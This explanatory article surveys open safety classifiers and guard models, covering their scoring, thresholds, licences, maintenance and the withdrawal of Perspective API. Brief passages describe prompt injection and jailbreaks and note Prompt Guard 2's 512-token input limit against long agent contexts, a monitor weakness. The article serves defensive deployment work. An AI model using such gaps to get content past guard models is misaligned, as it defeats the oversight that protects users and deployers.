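# Governance and Maintenance of Openly Released Safety Classifiers and Guard Models

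## What guard models are and what is released when they are opened

A safety classifier is a machine-learning model that labels or scores text, images or recordings for harm. Forums, games and social networks run these classifiers on what their users post. Chatbot developers also use them alongside AI models. A classifier used this way is called a guard model or guardrail, and is usually built on a large language model. It only assesses the text going into and out of the chatbot, so a developer can add, replace or remove it without altering the chatbot.

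Checking a prompt and checking a response are separate tasks. *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023), which describes an early guard model from Meta, treats them separately because users mostly ask for things and AI systems mostly provide them. In one of its examples, a user asks a harmless question about how to buy a tiger in America, and the AI system suggests stealing one from a zoo. A filter that checks only prompts would let that harmful response through.

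### From message to action

*PolicyLM-1B*, the hosting company Baseten's documentation page for a small guard model from Musubi Labs, gives the example of someone asking a chatbot how to make a bomb at home. Before the question reaches the chatbot, the deployer's software combines it with a list of harm categories in the exact layout that the guard model requires. The guard model returns a score between 0 and 1 for each category, in this case 0.91 for "Prompt harmful", which covers all the harms together, and 0.44 for violence. The software flags the question if the overall score is above a threshold. Musubi supplies two thresholds for this list, 0.46 for general use and 0.59 for deployers who want fewer false alarms, and 0.91 is above both. The violence score shows a reviewer what kind of harm the model detected, but it doesn't affect whether the question is flagged.

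A flag has no effect until the deployer writes a rule that turns it into an action. In the simple rule given in NVIDIA's *OpenAI Moderations API*, the chatbot refuses if OpenAI's moderation service flags the message or scores it above 0.5 for violence. Other deployers send flagged items to people for review. ROOST (Robust Open Online Safety Tools), a non-profit organisation, offers free software for both approaches. Ponak's *Welcoming Mistral's Shieldstral to the ROOST Model Community* describes how scores can feed ROOST's review console, Coop, or trigger automatic enforcement through its rules engine, Osprey. Musubi advises against leaving bans and takedowns to its model alone. *Moderation*, OpenAI's guide to its free service, likewise advises developers to treat scores as signals. In the guide's own example, a single frame from a war film scores 0.86 for violence and is flagged, although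 many services would show it.

If the prompt passes, the chatbot starts to answer and the response check begins. Many guard models need the whole response before they can assess it. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2025) describes two released versions, one that works this way and another that assesses each token (a word or piece of a word) as the chatbot produces it, so the software can stop an answer partway through. On a forum, a user's post goes through the same steps of scoring, threshold and action, though no chatbot is involved.

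### Counting the errors

In 1996, residents of Scunthorpe, England, could not sign up for the internet provider AOL because its profanity filter detected a four-letter profanity inside the town's name. *Welcoming Musubi's PolicyLM, and a Guide to Choosing Open Safety Models* (Ponak, Hunsberger and Jonak, 2026) uses the story to introduce a problem that every later design shares. A classifier can flag harmless items (false positives) and miss harmful ones (false negatives), and moving the threshold reduces one type of error but increases the other. The table shows an invented example of 100 messages, 10 harmful and 90 harmless.

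| | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful messages flagged | 8 | 6 |
| Harmful messages missed | 2 | 4 |
| Harmless messages wrongly flagged | 9 | 3 |
| Harmless messages let through | 81 | 87 |
| Recall: share of harmful messages flagged | 8 of 10 = 80% | 6 of 10 = 60% |
| False positive rate: share of harmless messages flagged | 9 of 90 = 10% | 3 of 90 = 3.3% |
| Precision: share of flagged messages that are harmful | 8 of 17 = 47% | 6 of 9 = 67% |

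At the lower threshold, more than half of the flags are wrong even though the false positive rate looks modest, because harmless messages outnumber harmful ones nine to one. Precision therefore depends on both the classifier and the base rate, which is the share of traffic that is harmful. Researchers often combine precision and recall into F1, their harmonic mean, which is 59% at the lower threshold and 63% at the higher one. Deployers cannot rely on F1 to choose a threshold, because a service for children, for example, may prefer the lower one and pay for the extra reviewers.

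Thresholds do not carry over from one model to another, or even between two uses of the same model. When a deployer supplies its own categories to PolicyLM, the recommended general threshold falls from 0.46 to 0.115 because the scores bunch towards zero. A deployer who assumed a cut-off of 0.5 would miss many harmful items. Deployers need published error rates to choose thresholds well. *Why AI Model Cards Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety*, a Tech Policy Press article by researchers from ROOST, Cornell and the model-hosting company Hugging Face, argues that without these rates for detectors of child sexual abuse material, safety teams set thresholds wrongly and put their human reviewers in the wrong places.

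### Four designs

The traditional design is a classifier with fixed labels. Its developers write a policy, label thousands of examples under it and train the model on them. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that the classifier infers the rules from what the flagged examples have in common, without being given the policy. Such models are quick and cheap to run, but changing the policy requires retraining.

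Llama Guard is a newer kind of guard model, a language model trained to answer "safe" or "unsafe". Its input includes numbered categories with descriptions, and when the answer is "unsafe" the model adds the numbers of the categories violated. The verdict comes first, so software can use the probability of that first token as a score. To train the model to apply only the categories listed in its input, Inan and colleagues deleted the violated category from some training examples and changed the correct answer to "safe". The Qwen Team added a third answer, "controversial", for content on which reasonable policies differ, and deployers decide whether to treat it as safe or unsafe.

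A reasoning guard model writes out an argument before its verdict, which a reviewer can check. For *GuardReasoner*, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025) had OpenAI's GPT-4o write 460,000 reasoning steps for about 127,000 labelled training examples. Writing out the argument takes extra time and tokens at run time. *Robust and Efficient Guardrails with Latent Reasoning* (Sai, Wen and Chen, 2026) describes a model that does its intermediate steps in internal numbers instead of words. It matched GuardReasoner's F1 while running 12.9 times faster and using 22.4 times fewer tokens. OpenAI acknowledges that its own reasoning guard can still be less accurate than a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples.

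The remaining design returns scores in a single pass and generates no text. PolicyLM scores all its categories at once. *Shieldstral* (2026), a technical report on a guard model from Mistral AI, describes a variant that handles one yes-or-no question at a time, such as whether the content promotes violence. The model produces one raw number each for "yes" and "no", and the score is exp(yes) / (exp(yes) + exp(no)), which lies between 0 and 1. The default threshold is 0.5.

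Deployers can combine fast classifiers with reasoning models. OpenAI uses small classifiers to flag content in areas such as biology and self-harm, then has a reasoning model examine the flagged content. In some recent product launches, safety reasoning took as much as 16% of total computing power, a share that few small platforms could spare. *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026) presents a family of guard models that combine both steps in one model, which first makes a quick decision about the risk and separately produces a detailed explanation.

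### What a release contains

When a model has open weights, others can download the trained model, the large file of numbers that training produces, and run it themselves. The developer can publish or withhold each of the other parts that went into the classifier.

| Part | What outsiders cannot do without it |
|---|---|
| Weights | Run the model on their own machines, or train it further |
| Training data | Find wrong labels and correct them |
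| Annotation guidelines, the instructions to the people who labelled the data | Label new examples in the same way as the old ones |
| Policy or taxonomy, the harm categories and their definitions | Know what a flag means |
| Code | Prepare inputs correctly, or repeat the training |
| Licence for commercial use | Build the model lawfully into a paid product |

Liu and colleagues released training data, code and models in three sizes, which is about as complete as these releases get. More often, developers release the weights and only describe the rest. The Qwen Team published its category definitions and released its weights under Apache 2.0, a licence that permits commercial use and modification. It also explained how it labelled 1.19 million training examples. Several of its own language models voted on most labels, and the team checked the method against a small set that people had labelled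 by hand. Outsiders can judge that procedure from the description, but they need the examples themselves to correct particular labels. Such corrections matter because, as the *Shieldstral* report notes, many public safety datasets contain harmless items labelled as harmful and vice versa.

Annotation guidelines attract less attention than data, but Inan and colleagues list them as a separate requirement because they set where the line falls within each category of the taxonomy. Code can also matter, since Musubi warns that formatting text in any layout other than its own shifts PolicyLM's scores, so the thresholds no longer fit. A release can also be open in one version and closed in another. According to Ponak, anyone can download CoPE-B's text classifier, but the version that also handles images is only for subscribers.

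### Download, online service or application

A free classifier is not necessarily open. OpenAI's moderation service is free up to a usage limit, but the model stays on the company's servers. A developer sends in text or images and gets back scores in 13 categories. Nobody outside the provider can adapt such a model by further training, which Inan and colleagues gave as one of their reasons for building Llama Guard. The provider also decides when the model changes, and OpenAI says that it plans to keep upgrading its model and that developers who rely on the scores may have to recalibrate. Developers can keep using one version, a practice known as version pinning, and *OpenAI Moderation Guardrail*, a documentation page from Mozilla.ai, shows how to request a dated model. This works only while OpenAI keeps that version running. A downloaded copy stays the same, including its faults, for as long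 as the deployer keeps the file.

Some classifiers are available only on application. On 16 November 2026 OpenAI announced a classifier that detects images of child sexual abuse and is free to organisations the company approves. According to ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026), an applicant must have a way to review flagged images and report them to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, which collects such reports in the United States. Access is restricted because the material is sensitive, but this means that users depend on OpenAI's continued approval.

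### Why classifiers age

Guard models need the same upkeep as other software. *Qwen3 Guard Stream*, another Mozilla.ai page, warns that the token-by-token version of Qwen's model fails with version 5 of Transformers, a widely used programming library, because the new version removed functions that the model's code uses. A programmer can fix this without expertise in harmful content.

Changes in language are harder to deal with. *Hatevolution* (Di Bonaventura, McGillivray and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "gammon", a word for ham that became a political insult. A classifier that learned the older meaning may mistake the insult for talk about food. *HALTT* (2026), a paper on hateful vocabulary over the past century, cites earlier studies that consistently found that classifiers perform much worse on posts written long before or after their training data.

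How fast this happens is less certain. Di Bonaventura and colleagues tested 20 language models on 3,000 Reddit posts from 2017 to 2022, and most became worse at detecting hateful posts over the period. The best model, GPT-4o, fell from an F1 of 0.76 to 0.60. But the mix of posts changed too. One weak model caught no hateful posts in any year, and its scores on the harmless ones imply that the hateful share of the sample fell from about half to about 30%. A smaller hateful share lowers precision, and therefore F1, even if the classifier's error rates stay the same. With GPT-4o's 2017 error rates and the 2022 mix, F1 would have been about 0.63, so ageing explains little of that model's decline.

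This objection does not apply to their other experiment. They replaced one word in each of 341 sentences with a recently coined word of the same meaning, which should not change the verdict. Six of the 20 models changed their verdict on more than a tenth of the sentences. Perspective API, a widely used comment-scoring service, did so on only 3%, which suggests that good training can limit such changes.

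New harms also appear, such as images of child abuse made with generative AI, which ROOST points to and which older tools cannot find by comparing uploads with known pictures. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) cites studies in which annotators' judgments of abusive language shifted from one labelling session to the next, so new labels may disagree with old ones even where the policy has not changed.

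To update a fixed-label classifier, a maintainer has to collect and label new examples, retrain the model and test it again. Models that take their rules from a policy prompt, written in ordinary language and supplied with each item, avoid some of this work, but rewriting a rule does not teach a model slang that was missing from its training data. Retraining also has side effects. When the Qwen Team doubled the proportion of safe examples in its training data, the model began to pass borderline items that it had previously flagged. A deployer who installs an update may therefore need to adjust the threshold.

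Most of this work depends on seeing recent content. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) describes a continuing cycle in which the company uses real-world data with identifying details removed, has experts label examples, and adds synthetic ones where needed. The publisher of a downloadable model does not receive such data from its users by default. Their messages stay on their own machines, and the publisher learns of a mistake only if someone reports it.

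## Release records: who maintains the models

A report of a mistake helps only if someone still maintains the model. The public evidence of maintenance consists of the announcements, code repositories, licences and model cards that developers publish with each version. A model card is a short document describing what a model does, how its developer trained it and where it fails.

The main families of guard models come from eight companies and one non-profit research institute, the Allen Institute for AI. Several of the companies build their guards from their own general-purpose language models. OpenAI made gpt-oss-safeguard from gpt-oss, and according to *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPU-Deployable Safety Classification* (Cruz Filho, Neves and colleagues, 2026), Google made ShieldGemma from its Gemma models.

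In the table, "none stated" means the developer's release pages contain no promise of support for a set period. A dash means there is no information either way.

| Family and maintainer | First release | Latest on record | Licence | Training data public? | Old versions available? | Where to report errors | Support period |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard (Meta) | December 2023 | Llama Guard 4, April 2025 | Llama Community License | No, method described | Yes | GitHub | None stated |
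| Prompt Guard (Meta) | – | Prompt Guard 2, April 2025 | – | Described in outline | – | GitHub | None stated |
| ShieldGemma (Google) | 2024 | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| WildGuard (Allen Institute for AI) | 2024 | – | – | Yes | – | – | – |
| Granite Guardian (IBM) | 2024 | – | Apache 2.0 | – | – | – | – |
| Aegis and Nemotron guards (NVIDIA) | 2024 | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| Qwen3Guard (Alibaba) | 2025 | – | Apache 2.0 | No, method described | – | – | – |
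| Shieldstral (Mistral AI) | August 2026 | Version 1.0, August 2026 | Apache 2.0 | Method described | – | – | – |
| CoPE (Zentropi) | – | CoPE-B-A4B, by May 2026 | Apache 2.0 for the text version | – | – | Online office hours | None in the launch announcement |
| gpt-oss-safeguard (OpenAI) | 2025 | 2025 | Apache 2.0 | – | – | ROOST Model Community | None stated |

OpenAI comes closest to promising maintenance. In *gpt-oss-safeguard-120b*, the model card for the larger of its two guards, it commits to using feedback from the ROOST Model Community, a group of safety practitioners who try out open models, and to working with the group on future releases. It does not say when this commitment ends or how quickly it will respond to faults. When ROOST announced Zentropi's CoPE-B-A4B, it invited users to question the Zentropi team at an online session on 10 June 2026. Meta's *Llama Protections*,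 an overview of the company's safety tools, names 21 partners but does not make any of them responsible for maintaining the guards.

Deployers can still run a downloaded model after support ends, but they become responsible for its upkeep. Without a stated support period, they cannot tell when support will end.

The training data column matters for the same reason, because whoever takes over a model needs examples to retrain it on. The Allen Institute published WildGuard's training set, WildGuardMix, and Cruz Filho and colleagues reused it for their own classifier. Mistral AI lists only Shieldstral's weights as open. *Introducing Shieldstral* explains how the company converted public datasets into one format, then had a language model rewrite harmless texts so that each broke one policy but not a closely related one. Outsiders could imitate this procedure but would get different examples.

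Copies of a model make it harder to tell who is responsible for it. NVIDIA runs Llama Guard 4 on its own servers, but NVIDIA's *Llama-Guard-4-12B Overview* states that the company neither owns nor developed the model. The Hugging Face account project-free-llama has uploaded a copy, *Llama Guard 4 12B*, with Meta's model card. If Meta corrected the model, users of that copy would get the correction only if the account's owner uploaded it too.

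### Llama Guard, version by version

Meta released the first Llama Guard in December 2023 as part of Purple Llama, a collection of tools for testing and protecting AI systems. Meta's *Introducing Purple Llama for Safe and Responsible AI Development* (2023) promised permissive licences for research and commercial use, and presented the project as a step towards standard safety tools that many developers would share. Meta was already advising Llama 2 developers to filter all of the model's inputs and outputs. Llama Guard gave them a ready-made filter, and Meta published the method behind it.

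Meta released Llama Guard 2 in the first half of 2024, rebuilt around a new harm policy from MLCommons, an industry consortium that develops AI benchmarks. Meta reported that it classified text more accurately than the first version and adapted better to categories that developers wrote themselves.

The third generation came in several sizes. VIPS's *Llama Guard 3*, a teaching site's profile of the model, dates the main version to July 2024, when Meta released Llama 3.1. It has 8 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. According to Meta's *Llama-Guard-3-8B*, this version moderates content in eight languages and was tuned for chatbots that search the web or run code. An 11-billion-parameter version could check images. Meta's *Llama-Guard-3-1B* describes a much smaller guard, made from Llama 3.2 and suited to phones and other devices with little computing power.

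Meta released Llama Guard 4 on Hugging Face on 29 April 2025 to accompany the Llama 4 models. It has 12 billion parameters and handles both text and images. Meta calls it "our latest safeguard model" in *Model Cards & Prompt formats* and describes it as a drop-in replacement for the 8-billion and 11-billion-parameter versions of Llama Guard 3, so developers can swap it in without redesigning their software.

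Replacing Llama Guard 3 with Llama Guard 4 still requires testing. The new model is 50% larger than the 8-billion-parameter version, so it needs more memory. For prompts that combine images and text, Meta tells developers to keep the text in English and leaves them to test other languages. Llama Guard 4 cannot classify an image without accompanying text, and Meta does not support its use on images made with generative AI. That last limit is hard to apply because deployers often cannot tell how a user made an image. The Llama Guard 4 page also reuses the list of harm categories on which Meta trained Llama Guard 3 as its example list.

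Meta did not replace its smallest guard model, the 1-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3, which it says is still useful on small devices. So phone app developers who want a guard model from Meta have to use the older generation.

Prompt Guard, by contrast, looks for attempts to take control of an AI system, whatever the subject of the text. These include prompt injections, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the system will read, such as a web page, and jailbreaks, in which a user writes a message intended to override the system's safety training. Bansal reports in *Welcoming Llama Guard 4 on Hugging Face Hub* that Prompt Guard 2 was released alongside Llama Guard 4. It comes in two sizes, 86 million and 22 million parameters, and the smaller one suits English text on limited hardware.

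Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2* contains the clearest upgrade instruction in the company's guard documentation: "Developers should migrate to Llama Prompt Guard 2". Meta also calls the model a drop-in replacement for all uses. However, according to the same page, version 2 no longer has a separate "injection" label and classifies text only as "benign" or "malicious". After the upgrade, software that blocks jailbreaks but only strips out injected text could no longer use the model's labels to tell the two apart.

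Meta released four generations of Llama Guard in less than 17 months. On 24 August 2026, almost 16 months after the fourth was released, Meta's developer documentation listed no newer guard model.

### Muse Spark and Muse Glimmer

In April 2026 Meta launched Muse Spark, a language model, but did not release its weights. The public could use it in Meta's apps, and selected partners could connect their software to it. *Life After Llama*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, adds that Meta did not disclose the model's size, design or training data. The article reports that developers who had built products on Llama were concerned, and calls the change a significant loss for them.

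Meta had usually released its guards to accompany new Llama models, but it released no new AI models in the year before Muse Spark. That gap, rather than the switch to a closed model, could explain why Llama Guard 4 had no successor up to April 2026. The lack of a successor is therefore weak evidence that Meta had lost interest in guards.

The events of August 2026 are stronger evidence. On 10 August Meta returned to open weights with Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model that runs on a well-equipped personal computer. Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) describes it as a smaller model trained from Muse and released under Apache 2.0. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, published a 6,500-word essay in favour of American open models the same day. Nolan (2026), in *Meta launches new open-weight AI models, as Mark Zuckerberg knocks U.S. ‘restrictions’*, reported that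 Meta also planned to open the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, then its most advanced model on the market.

Meta released no guard with its new open model, Muse Glimmer. The company's download list, *Muse Glimmer*, contains only the full model, two sets of files for running it on smaller machines, and a helper model that makes it faster. The model card, which the software company Unsloth reproduces in *Muse Glimmer 30B*, strongly recommends "additional guardrails" but does not name any. In the Llama 4 model card, by contrast, Meta told developers to add Llama Guard, Prompt Guard and Code Shield (a filter for insecure code), according to a summary by ConductAtlas.

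Meta tested Muse Glimmer with filters on its inputs and outputs. The card does not identify the filters, so outside developers cannot reproduce the system Meta evaluated.

Two weeks after the launch, Meta's documentation still directed developers to Llama Guard 4 and Prompt Guard 2, under the Llama heading. Meta designed Llama Guard 4 for Llama 4 and describes it as compatible with Llama 3, but does not say the same of Muse Glimmer. Developers can still use Llama Guard 4 with Muse Glimmer, because a guard model can read any chatbot's text, but they would have to measure for themselves how well the combination works.

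Muse Glimmer is meant to work as an agent that reads files and web pages and takes actions on a user's behalf, which exposes it to prompt injection. Meta reports that 28.4% of attacks succeeded against the model on Siren AgentDojo, a prompt injection test. Meta's tool for this problem, Prompt Guard 2, reads only 512 tokens at a time, while Muse Glimmer can take in at least 131,072. Meta advises developers to split long inputs into segments and scan them in parallel, which would require at least 256 scans to cover Muse Glimmer's full input.

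### What the licences allow

Five of the families in the table are released under Apache 2.0, which lets anyone use the model commercially, modify it, and redistribute it with the required notices. The licence sets no conditions on what deployers do with the verdicts, so it allows a forum to send a flagged threat to the police or a flagged image to a child-protection hotline, although privacy and reporting laws still apply. The model comes without a warranty, so the developer has no duty under the licence to fix faults, but anyone else may take over maintenance if the developer stops.

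Llama Guard comes with more conditions. It has its own licence, the Llama Community License, and users must request access on Hugging Face before they can download the models, according to Mozilla.ai's page on Llama Guard. Under the Llama 3.1 licence, which the software company Modular reproduces with its copy of Llama Guard 3, the materials are Meta's property, and an employee can accept the licence for an employer only with legal authority to do so. A trust and safety team may therefore need a lawyer's approval before it can try the model.

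Upgrading can mean going through this process again, because Llama Guard 4 falls under the separate Llama 4 licence. Deployers who use NVIDIA's hosted trial must also accept NVIDIA's terms. These requirements don't prevent commercial use, which Meta promised in 2023 and NVIDIA confirms for Llama Guard 4. But a company that chose Muse Glimmer for its simple Apache licence takes on Meta's older terms if it adds Meta's own guard.

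Restrictions on training data can hinder safety work more, because they affect what new classifiers can learn. Cruz Filho and colleagues set out to build small classifiers that run on ordinary processors, and sorted their training data by licence. Fifteen public sources, with 75,112 prompts, allowed commercial use. Another four, with 22,332 prompts, either forbade it or required anyone who built on the data to share the result on the same terms. The researchers excluded these four from the version intended for products.

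To measure the effect of leaving out the restricted data, they trained one of their simplest classifiers with and without it. Adding the data raised the average F1 across seven harm categories only slightly, from 0.422 to 0.427, and raised the false positive rate on harmless prompts from 16.7% to 19.3%. They concluded that leaving the data out barely hurt performance. That conclusion fits less well for self-harm, the rarest category, where F1 rose from 0.573 to 0.645 with the restricted data. Each figure comes from a single training run, so chance could account for differences of this size. A service for teenagers would want the experiment repeated before accepting that the licence restriction doesn't hurt performance.

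The loss is clearer for languages other than English. The researchers had two datasets of abusive comments in Brazilian Portuguese, both with licences that rule out commercial use. They set these datasets aside for later work, and their classifiers cover only English.

Llama Guard 3 labelled all the training prompts, so sorting the datasets did not settle every licensing question. A company that wants to sell one of these classifiers also has to check how Meta's licence allows the guard's output to be used.

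### Old versions in new research

In August 2026, Cruz Filho and colleagues described Llama Guard 3 as the current generation, more than 15 months after Meta released its successor. They used the 8-billion-parameter version to label about 97,000 prompts and as the standard for judging their own classifiers. Their finding that these small classifiers match Llama Guard on hostile prompts therefore applies to the older model.

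The choice of model was reasonable. The researchers compared several guards first, and their graphics card could not efficiently run models larger than 8 billion parameters, which would have ruled out Llama Guard 4. But the description will mislead readers who rely on it into thinking that the comparison is with Meta's newest guard.

Faults in an old version can also carry over to classifiers trained on its labels. Llama Guard 3, for instance, often failed to flag personal information, so the researchers corrected its labels on 1,711 invented records that they knew contained it. They also re-examined prompts that the guard had marked as safe in two collections of harmful requests. As they acknowledge, they could correct only the weaknesses their data revealed, and their classifiers learned any others along with the labels. An improved Llama Guard would not repair those classifiers unless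 someone relabelled the data and retrained them.

Some papers give too little detail for this check. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (Mohammad and Bayazıt, 2026) compares its own detection method with four guard models identified only as Guard A, B, C and D. Readers therefore cannot look up the models' release dates or find out whether the method would still compare well with their successors.

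Microsoft's model catalogue carries the 8-billion- and 1-billion-parameter versions of Llama Guard 3 and lists the larger one as last updated in August 2025, four months after Llama Guard 4 came out. A researcher could easily conclude from that date that the model is current. A notice on each old version that names its replacement would prevent this confusion. The old versions need to stay available because deployers who have pinned one need to be able to download it again, and other researchers need it to repeat published experiments.

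### Staff and budgets

Release records give dates and terms, but they do not show how many people work on a guard model or how much funding they have. For example, in March 2025 Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, listed the Purple Llama repository as active, with error reporting switched on, five open issues and a last change on 14 February. Having five open issues could mean that Meta's engineers deal with reports quickly, or that few users send any. The record does not show how many people answer reports or whether doing so is anyone's main job.

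Meta's reorganisation raises the same difficulty on a larger scale. In June 2025, two months after releasing Llama Guard 4, Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of the data-labelling company Scale AI and made Scale's co-founder its chief AI officer. It then began hiring for its new Superintelligence Labs, with some pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars. Meta could therefore afford to maintain a guard model, but this spending is not evidence that it assigned anyone to do so, and Meta does not state on its release pages whether the people who built Llama Guard still work on it.

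The long gap after Llama Guard 4 is therefore hard to interpret from release dates alone. Meta may consider the model good enough, be preparing a successor, or have moved the team to other work. Deployers have firmer information when a maintainer publicly announces that it is withdrawing a tool, as the maintainers of Perspective API and LLM Guard did.

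## Histories of two withdrawn tools

### Perspective API becomes a standard

Jigsaw, a unit of Google, launched Perspective API in 2017 to help websites deal with abusive comments. A website sent a comment to Jigsaw's servers and received a toxicity score between 0 and 1. Jigsaw defined toxic comments as rude or unreasonable ones that would probably drive people out of a conversation. The service also gave separate scores for insults, profanity, threats, identity attacks and severe toxicity. The New York Times and Vox Media built it into their comment systems, and Jigsaw (2021) announced in February 2021 that it was processing 500 million requests a day. Jigsaw called Perspective open source in the announcement. It had published training data and papers about the model's design, but it kept the model on its own servers.

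Academic researchers also adopted the service. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) sets out the reasons. Perspective was free, fast and available in 18 languages, and it returned a single number that was easy to analyse. Google's reputation made it credible before anyone had properly validated it. Later researchers chose it so that they could compare their results with those of earlier studies. AI companies used it too. Lucy Vasserman, Jigsaw's head of engineering and product, told Tech Brew that Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had used Perspective to test their models' output and reduce harmful training data (*How Google's forum moderation tool makes AI chatbots nicer*, 2023).

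Hartmann and colleagues searched three academic databases and found 241 papers that used or studied Perspective.

| Use of Perspective | Papers | What a scoring error would distort |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison with other detectors | 83 | Perspective's own reported accuracy |
| Grading what language models write | 61 | A model's safety score |
| Studying online discussion | 50 | A finding about how people behave |
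| Filtering training text | 29 | What a language model learns from |
| Criticism of Perspective | 18 | – |

In 140 of these papers, researchers relied on the scores to grade models, study discussions or filter text, so Perspective's errors passed into their results. The total of 241 is probably too low, because the team could not obtain 57 candidate papers and found 12 of the 241 only by following citations. The split between uses is less certain, because one researcher labelled the papers by hand. A language model used to check the labels agreed on the type of use in 80% of cases, and the team reconsidered every disagreement and changed three labels.

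### Scores that changed without notice

Jigsaw retrained Perspective over the years to keep up with changing language, which may help explain why the service performed well on newly coined words in the experiment by Di Bonaventura and colleagues. But Jigsaw published no version numbers and kept no changelog. It announced updates only in an online group, where it said it could not cover all of them. A researcher could therefore get different scores for the same text at different times without knowing why.

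Hartmann and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Pozzobon and colleagues that measured the effect. The study used a later version of Perspective to rescore RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of sentence openings that researchers use to test whether language models produce offensive continuations. About 10,000 openings went from toxic to non-toxic and 232 went the other way. The number labelled toxic fell by 49%, which implies a drop from roughly 20,000 to 10,000. The texts were identical, so the entire change came from Perspective.

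A change of that size can look like progress in AI safety. Suppose one team scored its language model for toxicity in 2020, and another scored a new model in 2023 and compared the result with the published 2020 figure. The new model would probably seem less toxic even if both models produced equally offensive text.

The rescoring also changed the ranking of the 37 models in the toxicity test of HELM, a widely used set of tests for language models. The newer version of Perspective must therefore have affected some models' scores more than others, since lowering every score by the same amount would have left the ranking unchanged.

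None of this shows which version was more accurate, since the older one may have flagged too much. People would have to label the openings to settle that. Version pinning would have avoided the problem for researchers, who could have kept one version for a study while publishers moved to the next.

Other features of the model were also hard to see from outside. Perspective scored only the first 501 characters of a text, so abuse after that point had no effect on the score. Jigsaw did not mention this limit in its published documentation. Its public definition required a toxic comment to be both rude and likely to make people leave, but its annotators could apply the label for either reason alone. In one test, an abusive Hindi word scored 0.10 and the same insult in English scored 0.97. Outsiders could not explain the gap because Jigsaw had not documented who its annotators were or how they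 had worked.

Some researchers used Perspective's scores to measure things it was not designed to detect. Gervais and colleagues compared the scores with human judgments of incivility in congressional tweets, and F1 was no higher than 0.33 at any threshold. This poor match is a serious problem for studies of political incivility, but it is weak evidence of how well Perspective worked in a newspaper's comment section. Perspective also performed very poorly at detecting hate speech in real-world posts, though it still did better than the models academics had built.

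Hartmann and colleagues qualify their criticism by noting that Jigsaw published model cards, training data and its own tests for bias, which gave critics far more to examine than they had with closed competitors. Jigsaw's researchers reported, for example, that an early version of Perspective scored the sentence "I am a gay man" as toxic, and Jigsaw then ran a public competition to reduce such errors. The long list of known faults is therefore not evidence that Perspective was worse than tools whose makers published less.

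### One tool as filter, labeller and grader

Developers used Perspective at several stages of building language models. Google and DeepMind scored their training text with it and removed what it flagged. Other researchers used its scores as labels for training new toxicity classifiers or for teaching language models to avoid offensive wording. Benchmarks such as RealToxicityPrompts used Perspective to grade the text that models generated.

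Hartmann and colleagues argue that this arrangement hid Perspective's mistakes. The service wrongly flagged African-American English more often than other text, so filtering training data with it removes a disproportionate amount of that dialect. A model trained on the remaining data understands the dialect less well and writes less of it. Perspective then flags fewer of the model's answers, so the model gets a better safety score, and a developer who relied only on that score would mistake the loss for an improvement.

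The same problem affects classifiers trained on Perspective's labels. If they are also evaluated against Perspective's labels, a classifier scores higher for repeating Perspective's mistakes than for correcting them. Labels from people or an unrelated classifier would at least make those mistakes visible.

The argument convincingly describes how errors could build up, but nobody has measured the size of the effect. Hartmann and colleagues acknowledge that they rely on qualitative evidence and their literature search. They also assigned each paper only one type of use, so their counts do not show how often Perspective was used as both a filter and a grader for the same model.

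### Perspective closes

In January 2026 Jigsaw emailed Perspective's users to announce that it was closing the service. The GitHub user qixils (2026) reproduced the email on 8 January in *Add Perspective API*, a proposal to add Perspective to a website that lists discontinued Google products. According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, the company handled requests for new access or higher limits until February 2026, and the service ends on 31 December 2026. Existing users had almost a year to leave, but Jigsaw offers no direct help with migration.

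Jigsaw's reasons for withdrawing Perspective are that advances in AI have left "less demand for a standalone tool specific to this area" and that its own mission has moved on to new challenges. Lower demand is plausible among publishers, who can now have a general language model assess comments against their own rules. But Jigsaw gave no usage figures, and in the same email it described Perspective as helpful to "thousands of partners".

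For a forum, the closure means replacing one component. Discourse, which makes forum software, had an official plugin that used Perspective to warn people before they posted or to send posts to moderators. After the announcement, Discourse staff recommended switching to a replacement. Forum owners who switch will also have to choose new thresholds.

Researchers have a harder problem, because even a more accurate classifier cannot reproduce earlier measurements. So before Perspective closed, Hartmann and colleagues ran 77 public datasets through it between 22 May and 28 August 2026. They obtained scores for 5.9 million texts, about 96% of those submitted. Most failures were in languages that Perspective does not support, such as Turkish and Finnish. For each text, the archive contains six scores and the request time, which had to serve in place of a version number.

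Developers of new classifiers can use the archive as a fixed point of comparison by scoring the same texts and seeing where their model disagrees with Perspective. However, about a third of the archive comes from a single collection of English comments, so it is a better guide to some uses than others. The archive contains only identifiers that match the original datasets, not the texts themselves, and some of the posts may have since disappeared from their original platforms.

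Researchers cannot use the archive to settle disputes about most older studies either, because it records how Perspective scored these texts in the summer of 2026, after years of unannounced retraining. Checking a score from 2020 would require the 2020 model, which only Jigsaw could provide. Hartmann and colleagues have asked Jigsaw to release its model versions and annotation guidelines, or to hand the project to a group that can maintain it.

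### LLM Guard loses its maintainer

The second tool, LLM Guard, was already available for anyone to download when its maintainer withdrew. It is a free toolkit from the security company Protect AI that checks a language model's inputs and outputs. Ecosyste.ms' *LLM Guard* dates the toolkit's code repository to July 2023. Oleksandr Yaremchuk, one of the toolkit's creators, said in Help Net Security's *LLM Guard* that the team wanted it to become the market's preferred open-source security toolkit.

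LLM Guard has 15 scanners for prompts and 20 for responses, and deployers switch on the ones they need. Some apply simple rules, such as a list of banned phrases, and others run classifiers from several sources. Protect AI trained its own model to detect prompt injection and, according to its release notes, also uses its own model to detect when a chatbot has refused to answer. The scanner that identifies programming languages uses another developer's model.

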